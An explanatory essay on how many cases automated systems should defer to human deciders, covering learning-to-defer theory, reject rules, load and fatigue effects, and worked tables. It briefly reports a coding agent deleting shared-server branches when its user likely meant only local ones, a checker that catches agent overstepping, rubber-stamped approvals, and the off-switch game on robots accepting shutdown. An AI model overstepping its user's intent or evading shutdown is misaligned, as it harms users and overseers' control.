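# How many decisions to leave to people when human capacity is limited

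## The question: how many cases should people decide?

Many automated systems, such as programs that grade eye scans, classify objects on a radar screen or book patients into appointments, leave some cases for people to decide. Whoever sets up such a system has to choose how many. In several models and experiments, the total value of the decisions rises with the share made by people up to a point and then falls, even before subtracting the cost of their time. This contradicts the common intuition that every extra human decision makes the outcome better or safer, and that wages are the only reason to limit them.

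A coding agent is a language model that writes software by running commands and editing files on its user's machine. Many times an hour, it must choose whether to act or stop and ask. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused lines of development in a code repository. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only local copies, which the agent could have settled with one question. But if an agent asks before every command, its user soon stops reading the questions. *Hedwig* (2026), a study of how developers oversee coding agents, distinguishes interruptions forced by the surrounding software, for instance before any terminal command, from those that occur when the model follows its prompt and chooses to ask.

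Asking more questions improved results in one study, but each extra question helped less than the one before. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on customer-service tasks, with another model playing the customer. With no limit on questions, the agents asked an average of 2.84 per session and scored 49.4 points out of 100. A cap of three questions lowered the score by 2.8 points, a cap of two by 4.0 and a cap of one by 7.1. The one-question cap preserved about half of the gain from asking, which implies that an agent that never asks would score roughly 35 or 36. The first permitted question therefore added about seven points, the second about three, and the third little more than one.

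These averages cover very different agents. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. For some agents, asking goes with worse results. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, and compared runs in which the agent asked a question with runs of the same task in which it did not. The runs with a question did better for four models and worse for five. Only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. In one typical failure, the agent asked which year was meant and the simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024. Simulated users do not get tired, so fatigue cannot explain any of these results, but we also cannot tell from them how real people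 would have answered.

### Deferral, share, load and capacity

A question to the user hands over one piece of a decision. *Deferral* hands over the whole: the automated system passes a case to a person, who then makes the decision. The *human share*, b, is the number or fraction of cases that people decide. With n cases, b = 0 means full automation and b = n means that people decide everything. The *utility curve*, U(b), is the expected total value of all the decisions, human and automated, at each human share:

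U(b) = E[value of the machine's n − b decisions + value of the people's b decisions].

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for assigning patients to appointments. A decision is worth 1 if the patient uses the appointment and 0 otherwise, and the best b is the value that maximizes U(b), which was 18 of 20 in their experiment. Because b = 0 and b = n are both options, the best b does at least as well, in expectation, as the machine alone or the person alone. That guarantee holds for the true best b, which still has to be found.

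U(b) does not account for the time people spend. Zhang and colleagues do, by subtracting a penalty from the task score for every question, with a larger penalty if the question is hard to read or not worth asking. With an illustrative penalty of three points per unit of attention, five of their eight models did best with one question and the other three with two or three. Subtracting this kind of penalty will give a peak to any curve that levels off, but a peak in the value of the decisions themselves needs another explanation.

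*Human quality* is the probability that a person decides a case correctly or, when decisions can't be classed as right or wrong, the expected value of the person's decision. The *human advantage* on a case is the expected value of the person's decision minus the expected value of the machine's. It can be large on one case and negative on another, even when the person and the machine are equally good on average.

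*Load* is the number of cases given to a person in a fixed period. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) call it task load in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* and assume that human performance falls as it grows. *Capacity* is the number of cases a person or team can decide in a given time at normal quality. A reviewer who can properly read 40 files an hour and receives 60 must read faster, leave some undone or let them wait. Load usually rises with the human share, b, but a manager who doubles the staff halves the load on each person without changing b.

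### Confidence scores and error rates

A system must estimate where it is likely to be wrong to choose which cases to defer to people. A *confidence score* is the system's estimate of the probability that its decision is right or will succeed. For example, a booking system might score a patient's Tuesday morning slot at 0.8, meaning it estimates an 80% chance that the patient will turn up. Scores are *calibrated* when they match observed frequencies. If 100 bookings each score 0.8 and about 80 of the patients come, the scores are calibrated at that level. If only 60 come, the system is overconfident.

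A calibrated score shows how accurate a program would be if it decided alone. Suppose a fact-checking program gives each statement a calibrated probability x of being true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) point out in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that automating the decision then gives the right answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The program is right 90% of the time at a score of 0.9, and also at 0.1, where it answers "false", but only half the time at 0.5. The human advantage depends on both the program's accuracy and how well a person would do on the same statement, and the score gives no information about the latter.

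Many signals used to measure confidence are not calibrated. One common method has a language model answer the same question several times and counts how many of the answers agree. Eight matching answers out of ten do not imply an 80% chance of being right. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, therefore have their system learn its real accuracy at each level of agreement from the experts who handle its deferred cases. The system learns the right answer only for cases it defers, so if it overestimates its accuracy at some level of agreement and stops deferring there, it no longer gets the evidence that would correct the estimate.

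A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error in yes-or-no decisions, so researchers often use two rates. The *true positive rate* is the fraction of real positives that the decider marks as positive. A radar operator who flags 18 of 20 hostile objects has a true positive rate of 90%. The *false positive rate* is the fraction of negatives that the decider wrongly marks as positive. If the same operator also flags 8 of 80 harmless objects, that rate is 10%. Kaza and colleagues use these two rates, each as a function of load, to measure how well people decide, and they assign a separate cost to each kind of error. In one of their worked examples, a missed positive costs 12 and a false alarm costs 8.

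The distinction matters most when positives are rare. Anthropic tested an automated checker that blocks dangerous actions by its coding agent. The checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions (its false positive rate) and caught 83% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped (its true positive rate). The second figure rests on few cases. A checker that let everything through would also have handled nearly all of the ordinary actions correctly, but it would have caught none of the 52 cases.

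### Deciding alone, deciding with advice, approving

Writers on "human oversight" or "human-AI collaboration" often run together three arrangements in which the person does quite different work.

In *sole decision*, the person decides the deferred case alone. In Kaza and colleagues' model, for example, the operator analyzes each referred object afresh, without access to the machine's observation, and her answer is final. The quality of human decisions then depends on the person, the case and the workload.

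In *advised decision*, the person still decides but sees the machine's prediction first, so the quality of their decisions depends partly on the advice. Participants in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave the program's predictions too little weight, and put in less effort when a prediction had high confidence. Once the program decided the high-confidence cases, people who saw its predictions on the remaining statements were barely more accurate than people who did not. This was one task with online participants, but it is a reason not to assume that advice always improves on sole decision.

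In *approval*, the machine chooses an action and a person allows or blocks it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks five roles for an agent's user, from leaving the least to the agent to leaving the most: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper lists rubber-stamping, or approval without real attention, among the open problems of the approver role. This is a real concern because users of one coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

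If an approver stops paying attention and approves everything, the outcome is the same as under full automation. A person making a sole decision has no proposal to fall back on, so careless work can make the result worse than full automation. The main subject here is sole decision, where the question of how many cases people should decide is clearest. Evidence from advised decision and approval is relevant where it measures how well people judge and what makes them judge worse.

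### Three shapes of the curve

Take ten cases of which the machine, left alone, gets six right. In the simplest pattern every deferral adds something, and the total climbs until a person decides all ten and gets nine right. The best policy is then to defer everything, if there are people to do it. In a second pattern the total climbs to eight when four cases have gone to the person and stays at eight however many follow. Further deferral does no harm, but it uses up human time for nothing. In the third the total reaches eight at four deferrals and then declines, to seven when the person decides all ten. Here extra deferral destroys value. (A curve that falls from the very first deferral is the same shape with its peak at zero.)

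The third curve peaks between its two ends, so comparing only the machine's six right with the person's seven misses the best arrangement, which beats both. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, found that dividing the work also did better in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and an algorithm alone 4%, but dividing the photographs between them brought the rate down to about 3.5%. Raghu and colleagues give two reasons for the gain. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, while a small group of others accounted for far more than their share of its mistakes. And because total human effort was fixed, every photograph the algorithm took over left more doctors' opinions for the rest.

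At least six mechanisms could make a curve rise and then fall:

- Ordering of cases: if a system first defers the cases on which people have the largest advantage, it comes in the end to cases that it decides better itself, and the total drops although nobody is tired or hurried.
- Unfinished cases: under a time limit a person may leave part of a large batch undecided, and a default or a random choice then fills the gap.
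- Fatigue: each case already decided in a session may lower human quality on the next, an effect that *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) represents by a running total of workload, and from which Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, derives a peak by assuming a fatigue curve, without measuring one in people.
- Delay: deferred cases wait in a queue, and in the model of Saketos and colleagues each waiting case adds a cost in every round, even though the experts at the end of the queue are always right.
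- Changed effort: people may work more or less carefully, and over time gain or lose skill, depending on which cases the system sends them and what it shows them alongside.
- Statistical error: an experimenter who estimates U(b) from a limited number of trials will find a highest point somewhere, and the true curve may be flat there or still rising.

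## The curve when human quality does not depend on load

Suppose a person is equally likely to get a case right whether she decides it alone or along with a hundred others, and no queue forms. The utility curve can still rise and fall, because cases differ and the system sends her some before others. The theory behind this ordering effect began with work on machines that could decline to answer.

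### From rejecting cases to deferring them

C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should refuse to classify an input, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states the version of his rule in which every refusal has a fixed cost. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a refusal cost c. If the machine's best answer is right with probability q, answering costs 1 − q on average, so the machine should refuse whenever

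1 − q > c.

With c = 0.2 and a yes-or-no question, the machine answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and refuses to answer in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer, so the machine only has to determine which side of each threshold the probability is on, not its exact value.

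Many systems that send their low-confidence cases to people follow Chow's rule in effect. The trouble is that c is one number for all cases. If refusing means handing the case to a person, the cost of refusing is the chance that the person gets it wrong, and that chance varies from case to case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore replaced the constant with the person's own loss. Write s = 1 for a case that goes to the person and s = 0 for a case that stays with the machine. The system then chooses the values of s, and trains the machine, to minimize

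L = Σ [(1 − s) × machine's loss + s × person's loss],

summed over all cases. They call this *learning to defer*, and they prove that it reduces to Chow's kind of problem when the person's loss is the same on every case.

One example is a program that looks for melanoma and is bad at recognizing the unpigmented kind. A rule that defers whenever the program's confidence is low sends those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing unpigmented melanoma, the program should decide those cases itself, even when its confidence is low. With an illness the doctor knows well, the program should defer even when it is fairly confident.

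Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when every error costs the same. The system should defer a case with features x when

P(person is right | x) ≥ P(machine's best answer is right | x).

In other words, the machine should defer when the human advantage is zero or more. The person may know things that x leaves out, such as the result of an extra test, and the probability on the left averages over them. A machine that is 95% sure should defer to someone who is right 99% of the time on such cases, but a machine that is 55% sure should not defer to someone who is right half the time. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) keeps the same comparison but allows for the burden of asking, so the system defers only when the machine's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a set amount.

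### Adding up the advantages

The shape of the curve follows from this comparison in a few lines. Let m be the expected value of the machine's decision on a case, h the expected value of the person's, and a = h − m the human advantage. If the machine decides everything, the total is the sum of all the m's, which is U(0). Moving one case to the person changes the total by that case's a and leaves everything else alone. The best way to defer exactly b cases is therefore to pick the b largest advantages. Number the cases so that a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … ≥ aₙ, and

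U(b) = U(0) + a₁ + a₂ + … + a_b.

The b-th deferral adds a_b, which is never more than the previous deferral added, so the curve is concave. It rises more and more slowly, levels off, and then falls faster and faster. The peak comes where the advantage reaches zero. If the person is better on every case, the peak is at b = n, and if she is worse on every case, it is at b = 0. The peak is in between exactly when she is better on some cases and worse on others. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) proves that this ranking is the best deterministic rule for a finite set of cases, and that a randomized rule could improve the average loss by at most 1/n.

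The sum is valid only if each h stays the same when people are given other cases as well. It also takes the machine as fixed, though a designer may get better results by retraining it. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) shows that a model trained to handle every case is usually not the best model for handling only some of them, because the cases that now go to people also influenced its training. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a machine that can only draw straight boundaries. The person classifies the larger group perfectly. A machine trained on both groups classifies neither of them well, but one trained only on the smaller group can do as well there as the data allow. If the designer retrains the machine for every b, each point of the curve belongs to a different machine, and the resulting curve can lie above that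 of any single machine and need not be concave.

### Ten cases

In this example, there are ten yes-or-no cases, on which the machine is right with probability .50, .60, .70, .80, .85, .90, .95, .97, .99 and .99. The person is right with probability .85 on each, so the person's advantages over the machine are, in order, .35, .25, .15, .05, 0, −.05, −.10, −.12, −.14 and −.14. The table gives the expected number of correct decisions under three ways of choosing which cases to defer to the person.

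| Human share b | Largest advantage first | At random | Smallest advantage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.25 | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 8.85 | 8.30 | 7.97 |
| 4 | 9.05 | 8.35 | 7.75 |
| 5 | 9.05 | 8.38 | 7.70 |
| 6 | 9.00 | 8.40 | 7.70 |
| 8 | 8.78 | 8.45 | 7.90 |
| 10 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The person is better than the machine overall, with 8.50 correct decisions against 8.25, but it is still a mistake to send her more than five cases. Her accuracy stays at 85% from the first case to the tenth. The number of correct decisions falls by 0.55 between b = 5 and b = 10 because her decisions replace machine decisions that were more likely to be correct.

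Random deferral gives a straight line. Each extra case adds 0.025 on average, so the line climbs slowly to the end and an observer would conclude that people should decide everything. All three columns start and finish at the same values because no cases are deferred at b = 0 and all of them are at b = 10, so the ranking makes no difference. Good ranking raises the middle of the curve, and the curve falls on the right as that gain shrinks to zero. If the curve still peaks under random deferral, something other than ordering must be causing the peak.

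Chow's rule works perfectly here because the person is equally good on all ten cases. With c set to .15, her error rate, the rule defers the four cases on which the machine's confidence is below 85%.

### "Exactly b" and "at most b"

The fall after b = 5 happens only if someone insists on filling the person's time. A regulator might require human decisions on 80% of cases, or a manager might hand out files until the day is full. A planner who may defer *at most* b cases can stop at four. Her best total is

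V(b) = the largest of U(0), U(1), …, U(b),

which in the example runs 8.25, 8.60, 8.85, 9.00, 9.05 and then stays at 9.05 however large b becomes. V can never fall, because any plan that was open to her with room for b cases is still open with room for b + 1.

Both versions appear in the literature, often with the same letter on the axis. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, in the appointment study, have people decide exactly b cases, so their curve can fall. Okati and colleagues set a ceiling. Their best policy defers a case when the machine's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than a threshold, and the threshold rises when capacity is short but never goes below zero, so spare capacity stays unused. The ceiling is an old idea too: according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow had solved the problem with a limit on the rate of refusals by 1957, alongside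 the one with a fixed cost. A falling curve under "exactly b" is therefore a reason to stop sending cases, and is not by itself a reason to have fewer people available. (Their wages may be, particularly if capacity has to be fixed in advance.)

The guarantee assumes that the planner can tell when the advantage turns negative. Suppose the machine's scores in the example are too low, each halfway between its real accuracy and .50. A case with a real accuracy of .80 then gets a score of .65, and one with .99 gets .745. All ten scores are now below the human accuracy of .85, so a planner who trusts them will defer as many cases as there is room for. She gets 9.05 with room for four and 8.50 with room for ten, so more capacity makes the result worse even though she is free not to use it.

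### When the scores or the ranking are wrong

The underconfident machine still ranked its cases correctly, so the curve was unchanged and the planner only picked the wrong point on it. An overconfident machine has the opposite effect and leads the planner to defer too few cases. If its scores are halfway between its real accuracy and 1, the two hardest cases get .75 and .80. The third gets .85, so the machine looks no worse than the person on that case. A planner who defers only the first two stops at 8.85.

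If cases are deferred in the wrong order, the curve can fall before it rises. Suppose the person is right only 40% of the time on the machine's hardest case, like the doctor with unpigmented melanoma. When cases are ranked by machine confidence, she gets that case first, and the total drops from 8.25 to 8.15 before climbing to 8.60 at b = 4. Ranking by advantage leaves the case with the machine, and the total reaches 8.70 with three deferrals. Someone who used the confidence ranking and stopped after one deferral because the total fell would miss the later gain.

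Some ranking errors matter little. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which deals with one model passing cases to another, shows that each wrong choice adds to the expected error in proportion to the difference between the two deciders' error probabilities. Mistakes about cases near the peak, where that difference is small, therefore do little harm. Another partial remedy, for a system that is overconfident about one kind of answer but not another, is to set a separate threshold for each class. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes this and shows that Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

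Raghu and colleagues compared rankings on real data, using retina photographs. Doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on only about 5% of the images. Ranking by only the algorithm's uncertainty gave better results than the algorithm or the doctors working by themselves. Ranking by the predicted difference between human and machine error did better still, and ranking by the true difference, which nobody would know in advance, did much better than that. Better ranking also enlarged the error-free group that could be left to the algorithm, from 35% of all images with uncertainty alone to 44% with predictions of both human and machine error. Human quality was not constant in this study, though, because each image got more doctors' opinions when fewer images went to doctors.

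*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more human review is needed when an agent's confidence does a poor job of separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In the study, 16 AI agents answered 750 audit questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and answers below a threshold went to a human reviewer. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the questions used to set the thresholds and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target accuracy of 76% for agent and reviewer together, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%.

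The two models differed in how well their confidence tracked correctness. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same model, the right answer had the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and about 60% for GPT-5.4, compared with 50% for guessing.

The two review figures are rough estimates. No clinician reviewed anything in this experiment. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time on whatever they received, although they note that real reviewers may do worse on the harder cases that a strict threshold selects. The thresholds also included a safety margin and could be set only at confidence values that an agent used, so both systems were well above the target, at an estimated 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4. This overshoot can reverse which system appears to need less review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were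 equally accurate and Qwen ranked its answers better, yet Qwen needed review for 61.9% of its answers and MiniMax for 33.9%.

Comparing the models at the same human share avoids this. On the half of the questions where each model was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%. If reviewers take the other half and get 90% right, overall accuracy is about 86.9% and 84.6%, so better ranking adds a little over two percentage points.

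All 16 systems did best when every question went to the reviewer, who was assumed to be right 90% of the time. At every threshold, the answers an agent kept were right less often than that. The agents may well have been more than 90% accurate on some questions, but no threshold on their stated confidence isolated a group of them. The ordering effect requires both cases on which the machine is better than the reviewer and a score that identifies them.

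A ranking can also fail by measuring what the person knows instead of what her decision is worth. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that when a system combines a person's opinion with its own estimate, the opinion has value only if it could change the action. They paired an X-ray classifier with five radiologists on five chest conditions, which made 25 pairings. When a correct detection and a correct all-clear were worth the same, a radiologist's opinion tended to be worth most on the cases where it most improved the prediction (an average correlation of 0.48). Making a correct all-clear worth five times as much did not change what the radiologists knew, but the system then acted only if disease was at least five times as likely as not. In 18 of the 25 pairings, no reading changed any action under this rule, and in the other seven the correlation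 was slightly negative.

### A single decision: the off-switch game

With only one case, b is either 0 or 1. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyze this choice for a robot that serves a human and has an action available. The action is worth U to the human, possibly less than zero, and the robot has only a probability distribution over U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. The gain from waiting is

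Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The first term is the value of her decision and the second is the value of the best the robot can do without her, so Δ is the human advantage for this one case.

A perfectly rational human allows the action exactly when U is zero or more. Waiting for the human is then never worse than deciding without them, and it is better whenever U could be either positive or negative. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so Δ is 4.

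Now suppose the human judges correctly only with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6q − 4(1 − q), or 10q − 4, which is more than the 2 from acting without waiting only if q is above 0.6. The robot's best guess, which is to act, is right with probability 0.6, so it should defer to a human who is right more often than that, as in Mozannar and Sontag's rule.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more lifelike kind of error, in which the human seldom goes wrong when a lot is at stake and often goes wrong when little is. Their human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), and a larger β makes her choices more random. If the robot's distribution over U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then

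Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override).

Here π′(U) is how fast her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and an override is a choice that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of overrides not being random, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the value that would be lost if they were random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. There is little doubt about what the car should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of it, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. When the human's choice has no connection with U, waiting never beats the better of acting and switching off.

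An overconfident machine will therefore defer too little, even to a good judge. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, change the game so that the robot learns the human's values from her stated preferences. They prove that when her rationality is limited, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about those values. The formula above shows why, since a robot that works from a single best estimate has σ² = 0, which removes the first term and leaves only the loss from overrides.

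### What calibrated scores cannot guarantee

In the ten-case example, the planner knew how accurate the person was on each case. In practice, a planner is more likely to have calibrated scores from the machine and a general idea of the person's accuracy. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) asked what a planner can guarantee if she knows only that every party's probabilities are calibrated. A strategy is any fixed rule that turns those probabilities into a yes or a no. It is *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party in every possible setting. It is *non-collaborative* if it always follows the same party, except possibly when that party's probability is exactly one half or another party's is exactly 0 or 1. The paper proves that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative. Averaging the probabilities, taking a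 majority vote and following the most confident party can therefore each be less accurate than the least accurate party.

An example with fifteen statements shows how this can happen. A machine and a person each score every statement for how likely it is to be true.

| Machine's score | Person's score | Number of statements | Number that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
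| 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 | 2 |

The machine and the person are both calibrated. Eight of the ten statements that each scores at 0.8 are true, and so are two of the five that each scores at 0.4. Each alone gets 11 of the 15 right. Suppose the machine decides the ten statements it is more confident about and defers the other five to the person. The machine gets eight of its ten right, but she gets only one of her five right, so the total is 9 of 15, which is worse than either alone. This happens even though the machine is right on only 60% of the deferred statements and the person is right on 73% of all the statements. The curve is lower in the middle than at either end, and the best number of statements to leave to the person is 0 or 15.

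The theorem is a worst-case result: every collaborative rule fails in some setting, but how often real settings are like that remains open. Calibration alone therefore can't justify a deferral rule. Peng and colleagues describe a safe but narrow arrangement in which one party makes every decision and the other overrides only when it is certain. Being 95% sure is not enough to override, because the 5% of errors may be exactly the cases on which the other party disagrees.

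Larger gains require more information about how the person's and the machine's errors are related. Independent errors would help, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, where a majority of independent voters who each tend to be right is more accurate than any one of them. But the planner can't assume independence, because the same features of a case may well mislead both the person and the machine. The planner instead needs a record of how both did on the same cases. Such a record for the fifteen statements would show that a statement is false whenever the two disagree and usually true when both score it at 0.4. Following that pattern gets 14 of 15 right. Learning to defer relies on records like this, which give the person's decision, the machine's decision and the right answer for each case. The records have to include cases the machine now decides, since those are the ones that would go to people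 if the human share grew.

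## When more cases mean less time for each

A person with 20 minutes can examine two cases more carefully than ten. Each extra deferral moves a case from the machine to the person and leaves her less time for the cases she already has. This loss of time can make the utility curve fall even while she is still better than the machine on every case she receives.

Engineers studying military surveillance were working on this problem more than a decade ago. In 2011, Hyun, Faied and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Nested Classification by Optimal Thresholding*, described a machine that can answer "true", "false" or "unknown" and passes the unknowns to a human operator. They took her accuracy from the Yerkes–Dodson law, a generalization from psychology that people do best at a middling level of demand. If W is the probability that a case reaches the operator and s is her accuracy at its best, they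 set her accuracy at

0.5 + (4s − 2) × W × (1 − W).

With s = 0.9, she is right 64% of the time when a tenth of the cases reach her, 90% when half do, and 50% when all of them do. Each extra case therefore improves her work on the others at first, but harms it later. Hyun and colleagues assumed this curve instead of measuring it, and they warn that the law is not a definitive rule. Kaza and colleagues, whose radar study supplied the definition of load, assume no particular shape. They use the error rates measured at each load in an experiment to calculate which cases to defer, and how many.

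### The referral index

A machine examines a batch of K cases, each positive or negative (a hostile or a harmless aircraft, for example), and estimates each case's probability p of being positive. It then decides some cases and defers the rest to one operator, who has a fixed total time for them, so her load is the number of deferred cases, b. Let T(b) be her true positive rate at that load and F(b) her false positive rate. Suppose the loss is 12 for a missed positive, 8 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct decision.

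If the machine decides the case itself, "negative" costs 12p on average and "positive" costs 8(1 − p), and it gives the cheaper answer:

M(p) = min{12p, 8(1 − p)}.

If the operator decides, the expected cost is

H(p, b) = 12p × [1 − T(b)] + 8(1 − p) × F(b).

The *referral index*, R(p, b) = M(p) − H(p, b), is the cost avoided by referring that case to a person at that load. The full model also allows for a fixed charge for each referral, which lowers every index by the same amount.

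The table gives the index for four cases at loads of 9, 12 and 15. For those loads, it assumes true positive rates of .87, .81 and .75 and false positive rates of .05, .12 and .20. These rates are close to what a simple account of the radar experiments predicts.

| Machine's probability p | R at load 9 | R at load 12 | R at load 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 0.68 | 0.11 | −0.54 |
| .40 | 3.94 | 3.31 | 2.64 |
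| .75 | 0.73 | 0.05 | −0.65 |
| .95 | −1.10 | −1.81 | −2.53 |

Deferring the case at .40 helps most, because the machine's two possible answers carry equal expected harm there. The case at .95 should stay with the machine at all three loads, since an operator who misses 13% of positives would do more harm than a machine with a 5% chance of being wrong. The index falls as load rises, but by different amounts for different cases, because extra misses hurt most on cases that are probably positive and extra false alarms hurt most on cases that are probably negative. The case at .75 ranks above the one at .10 at a load of 9 but below it at a load of 12, so the system has to rank the cases again for each load.

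A plain confidence ranking is enough in one special case. In *Decision Referrals in Human-Automation Teams*, the earlier conference version of the work, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan prove that the machine should defer the cases with p closest to one half if positives and negatives are equally common, both kinds of error carry the same penalty, correct decisions carry no penalty, and the operator makes the best possible use of what she observes.

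The proof that the b cases with the highest indices are the right ones to defer is short. Fix b. The operator's error rates are then also fixed, whichever b cases she gets. The total expected cost is M(p) summed over the cases the machine keeps plus H(p, b) summed over the deferred ones. Since H = M − R, this equals

(sum of M over all K cases) − (sum of R over the b deferred cases).

The first sum is the same whichever cases the system defers, so the total is lowest when the second sum is highest. This happens when the system defers the b cases with the largest indices.

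To find the best load b, the system repeats this for every possible load. For each one, it computes all the indices and adds up the b largest, then it picks the load with the highest sum. A batch of 20 has only 21 possible loads, including zero. Because the search uses the machine's actual probabilities for the batch, the best b can differ between batches.

A manager might prefer to give people the same number of cases every time, and in simulations this made results only slightly worse. Kaza and colleagues drew 25 sets of costs and noise levels, simulated 2,000 batches of 20 cases for each, and assumed an operator who became worse at telling positives from negatives as her load grew. The full search had about 17% lower costs than sending a fixed number of randomly chosen cases. Fixing the number in advance but still choosing the cases by index did almost as well as the full search. That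 fixed number is the value of b at which U(b), the average over batches defined earlier, is highest.

The method assumes that the operator's error rates depend on how many cases she gets, not on which ones. Kaza and colleagues assume that, given the true state of a case, the operator's observation is independent of the machine's. A blurred photograph breaks this assumption because it makes both the machine and the person unsure. If the cases with high indices are harder than average for people as well, error rates measured on ordinary cases will make deferral look better than it is.

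### Load cost

Let aᵢ(b) be the human advantage on case i when the person has b cases. The total is then

U(b) = U(0) + a₁(b) + a₂(b) + … + a_b(b).

This looks like the sum for constant human quality, but every term now changes when b does. If the first b cases stay the same when one more joins them, the change in the total is

U(b + 1) − U(b) = a_{b+1}(b + 1) − Σ [aᵢ(b) − aᵢ(b + 1)],

where the sum runs over the b cases the person already had. The first term is the advantage on the new case at the new load. The sum is the *load cost*, the loss that the new case causes on the others. Another deferral is worthwhile only if the new case's advantage exceeds its load cost. With constant human quality the load cost is zero, and the rule reduces to deferring for as long as the advantage is positive.

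This example uses the ten cases from the previous section, but the person's accuracy on each case she gets is .93 − .02b instead of a steady .85.

| b | Her accuracy | Advantage on the newest case | Load cost | Total, largest advantage first | Total, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .91 | .41 | 0 | 8.66 | 8.34 |
| 2 | .89 | .29 | .02 | 8.93 | 8.38 |
| 3 | .87 | .17 | .04 | 9.06 | 8.39 |
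| 4 | .85 | .05 | .06 | 9.05 | 8.35 |
| 5 | .83 | −.02 | .08 | 8.95 | 8.28 |
| 10 | .73 | −.26 | .18 | 7.30 | 7.30 |

Giving the person a fourth case lowers overall accuracy, even though she would still be more accurate than the machine on all four. She is right on the fourth case 85% of the time and the machine 80%, a gain of .05. But the extra case also lowers her accuracy on each of the other three by .02, a total loss of .06. It is therefore best to give her three cases.

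The last column separates this effect from the effect of ordering. With constant accuracy, random deferral gave a straight line that rose up to ten. Here the curve peaks at three and ends well below where it began. Better ranking raises the curve but can't remove this decline.

The planner has to measure the person's accuracy at the load she will actually have, because a trial at light load would be badly misleading. With one case at a time, she is right 91% of the time, while the machine averages 82.5%. The planner might therefore expect her to make 9.1 correct decisions out of ten if she did everything, but she would make only 7.3.

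Adding staff also changes the best number of cases to defer, which wouldn't happen if ordering were the only effect. If two equally good people split the deferred cases evenly, accuracy becomes .93 − .01b. The total is then 9.15 with three deferred cases, 9.21 with four and 9.20 with five, so the second person increases both the highest total and the number of cases to defer.

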